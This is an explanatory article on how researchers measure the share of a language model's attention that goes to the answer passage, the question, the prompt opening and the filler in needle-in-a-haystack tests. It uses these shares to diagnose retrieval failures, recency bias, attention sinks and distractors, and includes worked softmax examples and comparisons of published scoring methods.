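# Measuring how language models divide attention across a prompt to diagnose retrieval, recency bias and distraction

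## Attention weights and the four parts of a retrieval prompt

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a prompt contains a long document and a question about it, the answer often depends on one sentence, and the model has to carry that sentence's content to the point where the answer starts. Most current language models are transformers, which do this through attention. At each token, the model gives every token up to that point a weight between zero and one, and collects content in proportion to the weights. Researchers can record these weights, add them up separately for the passage with the answer, the question, the opening of the prompt and the remaining text, and compare the sums. The comparison can help explain why a model failed to retrieve a fact, although a large weight on a sentence does not guarantee that the model used it correctly.

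### What an attention head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation system. Inside the model a vector, that is, a list of numbers, stands for each token. An attention head is a unit that multiplies this vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives the token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of content would be useful at this token, the key encodes what a token has to match against, and the value holds the content that the head passes on. For a token *i* and any token *j* up to and including it, the head computes

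$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{z_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention logit *z* is the raw match score between two tokens. The softmax function, in the middle, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the resulting attention weights α are positive and sum to one. The head's output *o* is the average of the value vectors under those weights. The square root keeps the logits in a workable range: if the entries of the query and key are independent with variance one, their dot product has variance *d*, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large logits would push softmax into a region where training barely changes the model.

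If three tokens have logits (match scores) of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials of those logits are about 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the second logit rises to 2 as well, the weights become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first token's logit hasn't changed, but its weight has fallen by two fifths because the weights must sum to 1. A low weight on a passage can therefore mean that the passage matched poorly or that something else matched just as well.

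The weights add up to one even when no token matches a head's query, so the head must still give weight to some tokens and cannot indicate that none are relevant.

The limit *l* ≤ *i* in the formula is the causal mask. It sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When a prompt ends with a question, the document's tokens cannot attend to that question. The model can therefore match the document against the question only at the question and answer tokens.

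A model has many heads, each with its own matrices and its own attention weights. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer and six layers in each of its two halves. A model's attention to a sentence therefore consists of many numbers, with one weight per pair of tokens, per head, per layer. These weights are harder to interpret after the first layer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at every token, called the residual stream, so from the second layer on that vector already includes content from other tokens. A weight on the word "Paris" in a late layer is a weight on whatever has accumulated at that position. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in the original paper that attention might make models easier to interpret, and pointed to heads that seemed to follow the syntax of a sentence. The mixing between layers is one reason to treat that suggestion with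 care.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

To study retrieval, researchers need a prompt in which they know exactly where the answer is. The needle-in-a-haystack test supplies one: the experimenter hides a short fact in a long stretch of other text and asks the model about it. Papers commonly cite the version that Greg Kamradt released as code in November 2023, *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), which used essays by the programmer Paul Graham as the haystack. A close relative is the passkey test, in which the hidden fact is a random number. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, used a passkey prompt that divides neatly into parts:

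| Part of the prompt, in order | Content |
|---|---|
| Beginning segment | An instruction to find and memorize a piece of information in the text below |
| Filler | "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow", and so on, many times over |
| Target | "The pass key is 4817. Remember it. 4817 is the pass key." |
| Filler | More grass and sky |
| Query segment | "What is the pass key? The pass key is" |

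The beginning segment is the first tokens of the prompt, including any start marker the software inserts. The target is the passage that contains the answer, which researchers also call the needle, the evidence or the gold passage. The query segment is the question and the cue for the answer, and is unrelated to the query vectors inside an attention head. Everything else is filler. Experimenters change the prompt's length by adding or removing filler, and they also vary where the target appears.

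The reading token is the token whose outgoing attention the researcher measures. It is usually the last word of the prompt, here "is". The next token should be the start of the number, so the model must have the target's content available at this point. For one head, the target's attention share is the sum of the weights that the reading token gives to all the target's tokens. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) defines attention to the answer passage the same way. The shares of the four parts sum to one within a head, but the researcher still has to choose how to combine heads and layers.

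Small differences in the prompt change what a segment's share of attention can mean. Huang and colleagues draw the key at random from 1 to 50,000. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a passphrase of five random characters, so that no model can know the answer from its training data. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts a prompt from earlier work with a fixed needle, a sentence recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park, which a model might have seen in training. That prompt also opens with filler instead of an instruction, so a large share of attention on its beginning segment is unlikely to reflect use of an instruction.

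Lin and colleagues also ran an "easy mode", in which the target repeats the question before giving the answer. Within the context length used in training, their two ordinary transformers, each with about 760 million parameters, had perfect accuracy in easy mode but sometimes failed in the standard mode. The target was equally far away in both modes, so the difference came from its wording, which matched the query segment more closely in easy mode.

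The beginning of a prompt can attract attention for reasons unrelated to the question. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention without carrying relevant content. The term goes back to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). According to a survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models. The survey identifies a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and what it contributes, so high attention alone is not enough. Softmax forces a head to place its weight somewhere, and sinks take up some of it. A share of, say, 0.6 on the beginning of the prompt is therefore not evidence that the model was following the instruction.

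Recency bias is extra attention to text because it is near the reading token, regardless of its relevance. Designers sometimes build it in, as Lin and colleagues did with a "forget gate" that lowers the attention logits of earlier tokens by an amount that depends on the text in between. The bias can vary widely between heads of the same model. In their trained model, one head put nearly all its attention on nearby tokens, while another spread its attention over the whole context.

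### Neutral text and distractors

Filler is neutral text if it is plainly about something else, and a distractor if it resembles the target or the question but does not give the correct answer. Gao and colleagues used three grades of filler. The "easy" filler is the grass-and-sky text again, and the "random" filler is arbitrary Wikipedia passages. The "hard" filler, the only grade that counts as a distractor in this sense, is Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question. They used a language model to check these passages and removed any that contained the answer.

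*Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, gives an example of a target and its distractors. The question asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which the target gives as writing every week. One distractor gives the best advice from a college professor, another the classmate's worst advice, a third the advice of a classmate from high school, and a fourth some advice that the narrator no longer thinks is the best. Each shares most of its words with the target but differs in a detail that determines whether it answers the question. Across the 18 models tested, even one distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further.

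*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested how closely distractors must resemble the target to disrupt retrieval of a numeric code. When the distractors were codes with clearly different labels, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100% at every number of distractors tested. With the total fixed at fifty, making one distractor nearly indistinguishable from the target cut accuracy by about a third, and making two nearly indistinguishable cut it by about two thirds. Each figure rests on only 15 trials, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the contrast with the clearly different labels is large.

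Distractors have become more important as models have improved, because the test without them no longer distinguishes between good models. *LeRoPE* (2026), a comparison of ways to encode token positions, omits the single-needle test within the training length because all of its 2.5-billion-parameter models solve it. It uses between 1 and 31 distractor pairs instead.

### What an accuracy score leaves open

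Much of the interest in where models find information in a prompt goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested six models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 20% in the middle. It scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the right passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model scored lower than it did with no passages.

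Several models showed the same pattern in a simpler test, where the task was to return the random string paired with a given key, though Claude-1.3 scored almost perfectly. Putting the question before the list as well as after it made scores on the key test nearly perfect but hardly changed the pattern for the Wikipedia questions. The causal mask prevents earlier text from attending to a question at the end, which would explain why repeating the question helped on the key test, but the mask cannot fully explain the pattern because it persisted for the Wikipedia questions.

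Later studies have not always found this curve. Hong and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 on a simple needle test with the target at 11 different positions. They found no notable effect of position, although accuracy still fell as the prompt grew. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites later studies in which some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the preference shifts with the length of the prompt and the task.

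Liu and colleagues called the high right-hand end of their curve a recency bias. They measured accuracy, so a safer term is recency gap, meaning accuracy with the target late in the context minus accuracy with the target early. A recency bias in attention is one possible cause of such a gap, but the gap alone does not establish it.

That is the general difficulty with accuracy. In the passkey test of Huang and colleagues, a small model with ordinary softmax attention gave the right number in 6 of 100 trials at 4,000 tokens. The score does not reveal what happened in the other 94. At least four failures could lie behind a wrong answer in a retrieval test:

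- **The model overlooked the target.** The reading token's weights went to the sink or spread thinly over the filler, and the target's share was close to zero.
- **It preferred recent text.** Tokens near the end took the weight because of their position, and the target would have received more if it had stood later in the prompt.
- **It followed a distractor.** A similar passage matched the query vector as well as the target did, or better, and the answer probably repeats that passage's content.
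- **It found the target and misused it.** The target's share was high, but the content that reached the output was wrong or mixed with other content.

A shorter prompt may help when the model overlooks the target, and a different order may help against recency bias, but neither does much about a distractor that stays in the prompt. Attention shares could distinguish these cases, at least if a high share on the target goes with a right answer. Gao and colleagues start from this assumption and cite earlier work in which the target's share in certain heads correlated strongly with accuracy.

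In the fourth failure, the model attends to the target but still answers wrongly, and this is common in at least one task. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, showed 15 open models a stream of letters, had them report whether each letter matched the one *N* places back, and measured attention in the five heads that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a true match, those heads had attended elsewhere in only 16% of cases at *N* = 2, 7% at *N* = 3 and 8% at *N* = 4. In the remaining misses, they had attended to the target. Sometimes their output already favored the wrong answer, and sometimes it favored the right one, which was then lost in later layers. The criterion was lenient, since a target counted as found if its line got at least as much attention as the lines directly before and after it, so its share of total attention could still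 have been small.

The same models made another kind of error that looks like distraction. When the current letter had also appeared one place too early or too late, they often reported a match. In 91–96% of these false alarms, a neighbouring line, typically the one with the repeated letter, received more attention than the target, which is consistent with the wrong answer. But a simple classifier Gong trained on the models' internal vectors could detect that the letter was in the wrong place, and at *N* = 2 it was right on a median of 95% of the false alarms. The models therefore answered wrongly even though their vectors contained the information needed to reject the distractor. Attention to a distractor shows where a head found its match, but not whether a different distribution of attention would have corrected the answer.

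All of this requires access to a model's internals. A company that offers its model only through an online interface typically returns text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no attention weights. Of the leading models in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), only Meta's Llama 4 models had openly available weights. Outside researchers can therefore measure recency bias only in open models, although they can measure a recency gap in any model they can query. Gong's 15 models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters.

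## How the share of attention on each part is measured

To measure attention shares, researchers run the model once and add up the attention weights on each part of the prompt. The result depends on which token they read from, which heads they count, and what they compare the sum with, so two papers can report very different amounts of attention on the target for the same model and prompt.

### The procedure

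1. Split the prompt into tokens with the model's own tokenizer, and label each token as beginning, target, query or filler.
2. Choose the reading token, or several reading tokens.
3. Run the model on the prompt and, for each head, keep the row of weights that the reading token gives to itself and all earlier tokens.
4. Add up each row within each segment.
5. Average the sums over reading tokens, heads, layers and prompts.

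As a formula, the attention share of a segment *G* is

$$A_G = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\ \frac{1}{|R_p|}\sum_{i \in R_p}\ \sum_{j \in G_p} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

where *P* is the set of prompts, *H* the set of heads (from one layer or many), $R_p$ the reading tokens in prompt *p*, and $G_p$ the segment's tokens in that prompt. The last sum, over *j*, is the share for one head and one reading token. Everything to its left is averaging. If every token belongs to exactly one segment, the shares still sum to one after the averaging.

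Labelling needs some care because tokenizers split text differently. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), a four-digit code hidden in other text took up five tokens in two of the model families tested and three in the other two. A target with more tokens receives more total attention even if each token gets the same amount.

Some tokens fit none of the four parts. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, asked a model that accepts images about one picture among up to five distractor pictures. They put the markers between the pictures and the instructions about answer format in a separate group. They also gave the final token, where the answer starts, its own group, since its weight on itself would otherwise count as attention to the question.

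### One set of weights, four diagnoses

The table below uses invented numbers for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, with each segment's share of attention in the third column. A segment's even share is what it would get if every token had equal weight, which is the segment's length in tokens divided by 1,000.

| Segment | Tokens | Share | Even share | Share ÷ even share | Share without beginning | Share without beginning and query |
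|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 4 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 112.5 | – | – |
| Target | 20 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 4.0 | 0.145 | 0.286 |
| Query | 30 | 0.27 | 0.030 | 9.0 | 0.491 | – |
| Filler | 946 | 0.20 | 0.946 | 0.2 | 0.364 | 0.714 |

The raw shares suggest that the model overlooked the target, which got 8% of the attention while four tokens at the beginning got 45%.

Comparing the target's attention with an even share leads to the opposite conclusion, that the model found the target. The target got four times as much attention as its length alone would give it. Per token, it got 0.004, against about 0.0002 for the filler, or 19 times as much.

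A researcher who considers the beginning of the prompt only an attention sink will remove its share and divide the others by the remaining 0.55. This raises the target's share to 0.145 and the query segment's to almost half. The query's large share may reflect recency bias, since the query is right next to the reading token, but it may also reflect the question's relevance to the answer.

Within the document, excluding the query, the filler receives two and a half times the target's share of attention. That suggests distraction, although the filler is also 47 times as long.

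The four totals don't show whether a distractor gets more attention than the target, because they don't show how the filler's 0.20 is spread. If it is spread evenly, any 20 tokens of filler hold about 0.004, far less than the target's 0.08. If one 20-token distractor in the filler holds 0.12 of the 0.20, it gets more attention than the target, but the numbers in the table are the same.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, got around this by also recording the highest share of any single irrelevant document. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and kept only questions that the model could answer from that document alone. These are the average shares in the head that attended to the relevant document most:

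| Document | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 0.290 | 0.106 |
| Highest single irrelevant document | 0.125 | 0.202 |
| All 19 irrelevant documents together | 0.437 | 0.612 |

The filler as a whole received the larger share of attention for both right and wrong answers. The comparison with the strongest single competing part reversed between right and wrong answers, so it is more useful for diagnosing distraction.

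Ratios to the even share also have a weakness, because they grow with the length of the prompt even when the share itself stays the same. The 2026 paper *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that in a context of 160 tokens, a share near 0.5 on the first token is about eighty times the even share. At 1,600 tokens, the same share would be about 800 times the even share. These ratios are therefore safest for comparing prompts of the same length.

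### Removing the sink

When the sink is removed, the result also depends on whether this is done before or after averaging over heads. Suppose the shares in the example are averages over two heads. One gives 0.90 to the beginning and 0.09 to the target, and the other gives nothing to the beginning and 0.07 to the target. The averages are 0.45 and 0.08, as in the table, and removing the beginning from these averages raises the target's share to 0.145. If the researcher instead removes the beginning from each head before averaging, the target's shares are 0.90 and 0.07, which average 0.485. Most of that average comes from the first head, which originally gave the target only 9% of its attention.

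The sink's share can also be informative. In *AttnComp*, Luo, Cao and Luo (2025) gave a model questions with 20 documents each and made the documents progressively less relevant, down to a random selection. Attention to the first token rose as relevance fell. When no document is useful, a head may put its weight on the sink, and excluding the sink from the calculation then hides the failure. For example, if a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the beginning, 0.05 on the target and 0.05 elsewhere, excluding the beginning raises the target's share to 0.5, but the target's content still has a weight of only 0.05 in the head's output.

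The sink's share also depends on how much text the prompt contains. In the head from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the sink received 0.187 of the attention when the prompt held only the relevant document and 0.105 when it held all 20. Liu included the sink, but it is safer to report the sink's share separately and to give the target's share both with and without the sink.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, used a different correction. They ran the prompt a second time with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracted the attention each passage got in that run. This is meant to remove attention that a passage gets regardless of the question, for example because of its position. The result can be negative, so it is no longer a share, but it comes closer to measuring the question's effect.

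### Sum, mean or maximum

An attention share is a sum over tokens, so longer passages tend to get larger shares. Zhu and colleagues did not correct for length because their documents were of similar size. When passages differ in length, averaging over tokens removes this advantage but gives a low score to a long passage in which only one word matters. Taking the maximum instead reflects the attention on that word but leaves out the rest of the passage.

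Whether a passage's attention is measured by its total or by its highest single-token weight can determine whether the measurement works. *InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) took passages that supported the answer to a question and made two false versions of each, with the same structure but different facts. It then ranked the three passages by the attention they received from the answer's tokens, and scored each ranking as one divided by the position of the true passage. Random ranking would score 0.61 on average. Ranking by total attention scored 0.588, slightly worse than chance, while ranking by the highest weight on any single token scored 0.792. This is probably because the three passages differed in only a few words, which have little effect on a sum over the whole passage.

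When the model has to use several targets at once, the spread between them matters as well. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, a 2026 study of counting in long contexts, combines the total with the spread in a "broad" score:

$$B = \frac{M\, e^{H}}{N}$$

Here *M* is the total attention on all *N* targets and *H* is the entropy of its distribution among them, so $e^H$ is the effective number of targets attended to. If a head splits 0.4 of its attention equally among ten targets, the score is 0.4. If it puts all of that 0.4 on one target, the score is 0.04. Counting requires the even pattern, but the plain sum is 0.4 in both cases and so doesn't distinguish them.

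### Choosing the reading token

The simplest choice is to measure attention from the last prompt token, because the model produces the first token of the answer from that position. Liu measured attention only from there. This can miss much of the attention to the document, though, because the question's tokens have already attended to it and the last token can get that information from them.

Huynh and colleagues measured attention from the last token and from the question's tokens in the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last token gave more than 90% of its attention to text. Adding five distractor pictures raised its attention to all pictures only from 3.6% to 5.1%, averaged over layers, so someone measuring from that token alone would conclude that the distractors hardly mattered. The question's tokens gave 10–15% of their attention to pictures, and the target's share of that attention fell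 sharply as distractors were added. With one distractor, the target got 57–66%, depending on the benchmark, and with five it got 23–39%. This was still more than an even share of one in six, but the five distractors together got most of the attention to pictures. Blocking attention to the distractors from the text after the pictures also corrected far more errors than blocking it from the last token alone, which suggests that the question's tokens were the better place to measure attention.

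Averaging over the question's tokens gives words such as "what" and "the" as much weight as the word that identifies the fact, even though processing them may require little information from the document. The averaging also works only if the question comes after the document, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

A third option is to measure attention from the generated tokens. An answer usually has several tokens, and the model may have to attend to the target again for each one, so Zhu and colleagues averaged over the whole response. But the measurement then depends on what the model writes. A long, polite answer contains many tokens that don't depend on the document, which lowers the average.

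When a model reasons in writing before it answers, low attention from the final token to the target does not mean that the model never attended to it. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave models a sequence of letters and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. Direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters. When the models reasoned first, every letter influenced the answer almost equally, yet the final token's attention to the letters hardly changed and still favored the two ends of the sequence. In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model had gone through the letters and written down counts while reasoning, and the final token attended partly to those counts.

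Xue and colleagues also rescaled the final token's attention so that its weights on the letters summed to one. This works for comparing early letters with late ones, but it doesn't show how much attention the letters got in total.

### Finding the heads that retrieve

Averaging over all heads mixes the few that look up facts with the many that do something else. An average target share of 0.08 across 32 heads could mean that every head gave the target 0.08, or that two heads gave it 0.80 and the other thirty gave it 0.032. The second case would be strong evidence of retrieval, and real models are closer to it. Of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, Zhu and colleagues found only 37 that gave the relevant document more than 0.1 on average, and two that gave it more than 0.2.

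*LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines Evidence Attention Mass as the attention that generated tokens give to the evidence, and reports it averaged over all layers and heads. This average can show that one model attends to the evidence more than another, but a low value is only weak evidence of whether any particular head attended to it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured attention only from the last token in the last layer. This probably misses much of the retrieval, because most of the 37 heads in Llama-3.2-3B were in layers 8 to 18 of 28, counting from zero, and Luo and colleagues also found heads that picked out evidence in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues reduced the last token's attention weights to an "Attention Balance Score", which is highest when the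 weighted average position is the middle of the prompt. A head that splits its attention equally between the first and last tokens therefore gets a perfect score, even though it gives none to the tokens in between.

The common alternative is to find the retrieval heads first and measure only those. The method goes back to Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, who looked for heads that copy. While the model writes its answer, a head scores a hit if the token that gets its highest weight is in the needle and is the same as the token the model is writing. The retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that the head copies in this way:

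$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head *h* copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues used three needles, each at 20 context lengths and 10 depths, which makes about 600 tests per model, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. About 3–6% of heads passed, while 45–73% scored exactly zero.

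Fine-tuned models kept largely the same retrieval heads as the models they came from, and the heads' scores in the two versions had correlations above 0.8. Some heads were active in every test, including 12 in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, while others were active only for certain words. When Wu and colleagues switched off about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50% on a needle test with new needles. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less.

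They also found that when an intact model copied the wrong passage, these heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When the model made up an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token, which fits the link between sinks and irrelevant text that Luo and colleagues reported.

The copying rule gives no credit to a head that finds the right passage when the answer is worded differently from the passage. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored heads by how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant passages. They call this measure QRscore, and they used realistic questions about long texts instead of needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the copying rule. Switching off their 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off the 32 copying heads had a much smaller effect, even though those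 heads were selected on needle tests.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different sets of 16 heads could find relevant messages in long chat histories. Each number is the percentage of relevant messages found:

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads (no selection) | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Selected by copying, on needle prompts | 81.5 | 70.7 |
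| Selected by QRscore, on needle prompts | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Selected by QRscore, on realistic questions | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The new score and the new prompts both helped. The score accounted for most of the improvement in Qwen, while the two contributed about equally in Llama.

### Why the selection needs separate prompts

If a researcher picks the heads that attend most to the target and then reports their attention to it on the same prompts, the share will be high almost regardless of what the model did. With a thousand heads, a few will give the target a large share by chance. On a prompt where the model failed, this procedure could suggest that the model had found the target and misused it.

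*Gathered, Not Admitted*, from August 2026, shows how much selecting the largest value can inflate a difference. It compares how far the heads of one layer shifted their attention toward a passage with the shift in three other layers. The layer's largest shift was 4.5 times the median of the others, but the ratio was 1.90 between medians and 1.16 between largest shifts. After the heads were shuffled between layers, a randomly chosen layer still reached 3.46 on the first comparison, so most of the 4.5 came from comparing a maximum with a median.

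The usual remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Zhu and colleagues split their 2,654 questions in half. Zhang and colleagues chose heads using 70 questions about chat histories for one task and 128 search questions for another, and left these questions out of the evaluation. Samples of that size seem to be enough, since the top 64 heads chosen from three separate sets of 128 questions had at least 50 in common in both models tested. Xue and colleagues chose heads on separate conversations and used the same heads for direct and reasoned answers, so a difference between the two could not come from the choice of heads.

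Liu's separation is weaker. He picked eight heads for each setup using short prompts without filler, then measured the same heads as he added filler. Their attention in the short prompts is high partly because he selected for it, so some later decline would be expected even if the filler had no special effect. Comparing different kinds of filler at the same length avoids this problem.

The control heads also need to be chosen carefully. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, another 2026 paper, points out that when all heads are ranked together, a few layers can dominate the ranking. If the random controls come from the whole model, a difference between the two groups may be due mostly to which layers the heads are in. Taking a fixed number of heads from every layer for both groups makes the comparison fairer.

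### The published scores compared

Most published scores apply the general formula to different reading tokens and heads. Zhu and colleagues call their measure contextual scoring.

| Score | Reading tokens | What it records for the target | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRscore (Zhang and colleagues) | All question tokens | Sum of weights | Top 16 or 32, chosen on other prompts |
| Contextual scoring (Zhu and colleagues) | All generated tokens | Sum of weights | Top heads, chosen on other prompts |
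| Evidence Attention Mass (Yuan and colleagues) | All generated tokens | Sum of weights | All |
| Evidence attention (Liu) | Last prompt token | Sum of weights | Top eight, chosen in short prompts |
| Copy-based retrieval score (Wu and colleagues) | Each generated token | Whether the highest weight is on the token being written | Scored one by one |

Unlike the other measures, the copy-based score ignores the size of the weights. A head gets full credit if the right token receives its largest weight, even if that weight is only 0.02, but gets none if it gives 0.4 to the right token and 0.5 to the sink. The score also depends on the model writing words from the needle, so it is close to zero whenever the answer is wrong, regardless of what the heads attended to. It is therefore better for finding heads than for diagnosing a failed prompt.

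The copying rule is still used to describe whole models. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) defines retrieval heads by it, and *When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare two fine-tuned versions of one model. The version trained on long texts had a total score of 16.94 over all heads, and the version trained on short texts had 15.39. Thirty-five retrieval heads scored higher in the long-text version, and eleven scored higher in the short-text version.

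The four scores that sum weights can also differ without any of them being wrong. If the question's tokens attend to the target and the last token gets the result from those tokens, QRscore will be high and Liu's measure low. A researcher needs both scores to tell that the model located the target before the last token.

### Missing weights and weights of zero

The software that runs large models often does not provide attention weights. A prompt of 32,000 tokens has about a billion pairs of tokens, so the full table of weights for one head takes about two gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Fast attention routines such as FlashAttention avoid storing the table by computing it in blocks and keeping only the heads' outputs.

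Measuring attention shares requires only the rows of the reading tokens. One row from each of the 1,024 heads takes about 65 megabytes in total. A researcher can process the document with the fast routine, keep the key vectors, and then compute the last token's row with the ordinary softmax formula. Using all the question tokens or a long written answer multiplies the memory needed by the number of reading tokens, which is one reason to read only from the last token.

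Very small weights cause a different problem because computers store numbers with limited precision. A weight that is too small becomes exactly zero, which is called underflow. *When Attention Goes Blind* (August 2026) examines this in models that use ALiBi, a method that lowers each attention logit in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For a reading token at position 2,048, 35.6% of the weights, averaged over heads, were small enough to become zero. The softmax then divides the total among the remaining tokens.

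For a sum this hardly matters, since the lost weights were tiny to begin with. It matters for logarithms and ratios, because a zero does not show whether the target narrowly lost or never had a chance. Attention logits keep that information. They also isolate the match between two tokens from the competition, because the difference between two logits depends only on the ratio of the two weights:

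$$z_{ij} - z_{ik} = \ln \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}}$$

Gao and colleagues used such logit margins in retrieval heads. In the invented example, if the weights are even within each segment, the target's margin over the filler is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. Adding 946 more tokens of the same filler would lower the target's share from 0.08 to about 0.067 but leave the margin at 2.9. If the share falls while the margin stays steady, the target is competing with more text. A falling margin means that the target matches less well or the competing text matches better.

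## What softmax theory predicts for each part's share

The softmax formula gives each part's share of a head's attention once the logits and the length of every part of the prompt are known. It can therefore be used to calculate how much filler and how many distractors a prompt can contain before the target's share becomes small. It does not explain why tokens in some positions have higher logits than others, and the several theories that try to explain this partly contradict each other.

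### The share formula

Take one head and one reading token, and suppose that all tokens in a segment have the same attention logit. The target has $n_T$ tokens with logit $z_T$, and each competing segment *s* has $n_s$ tokens with logit $z_s$. The target's share is then

$$A_T = \frac{n_T\, e^{z_T}}{n_T\, e^{z_T} + \sum_s n_s\, e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n_T}\, e^{-\Delta_s}}, \qquad \Delta_s = z_T - z_s$$

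Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $n_T e^{z_T}$ gives the second. $\Delta_s$ is the target's logit margin over segment *s*. Each competing segment adds a term to the sum equal to its length divided by the target's, times $e^{-\Delta_s}$. A segment can therefore take attention from the target by being long or by matching the query well.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a closely related bound for a single-token target in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. If at least *m* other tokens have logits no more than Δ below the target's, the target's attention weight is at most $1/(1 + m e^{-\Delta})$.

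In practice, logits vary within a segment, and the exponential gives the highest ones disproportionate weight. If the logits of a long filler follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the filler takes as much attention as if every logit were σ²/2 above the average. With σ = 2, an average margin of 8 has the same effect as a margin of 6. Using the average filler logit in the formula therefore overestimates the target's share.

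### Why the first distractors do most of the damage

In a prompt with a 20-token target and 100,000 tokens of filler at a margin of 8, each filler token gets $e^{-8}$, or about 0.00034, of the weight of a target token. There are 5,000 times as many filler tokens, so together they get about 1.68 times the target's total weight. If we ignore the sink and the question, the target's share is 1/2.68, or about 0.37.

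Suppose distractors at a margin of 2.5 replace some of the filler and the total length stays the same. Each distractor token gets about 0.082 of a target token's weight, which is 245 times the weight of a neutral filler token.

| Part of the filler that is distractors | Sum of the competing terms | Target's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 0.37 |
| 1% (50 passages of 20 tokens) | 5.76 | 0.15 |
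| 10% (500 passages) | 42.6 | 0.02 |
| All of it (5,000 passages) | 410 | 0.002 |

The first 50 distractors remove 60% of the target's share, while the last 4,500 lower it by only 0.02 because it is already small by then. The share is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the sum of the competing terms. Its slope with respect to *x* is minus the square of the share, so the first distractor lowers the share by about 0.011 and the 501st by about 0.00004.

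Accuracy followed a similar curve in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, by Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues. It fell steeply with the first two nearly indistinguishable distractors, stayed between 7% and 13% with five to 35, and reached zero at 50. Competition for attention could explain this, but so could guessing. The distractors repeated the target's wording and changed only the number, so the question could hardly single out the target. A model that guessed among the codes would be right 50% of the time with one distractor, 33% with two and 17% with five. The observed figures were 67%, 33% and 7%, which are close to those rates given only 15 trials each.

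### Dilution

The target's share also falls as neutral filler text gets longer, an effect called dilution. With the margin fixed at 8, the 20-token target gets 0.86 of the attention among 10,000 tokens of filler, 0.37 among 100,000 and 0.06 among a million. To keep the share constant, the margin must rise by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the filler becomes ten times longer.

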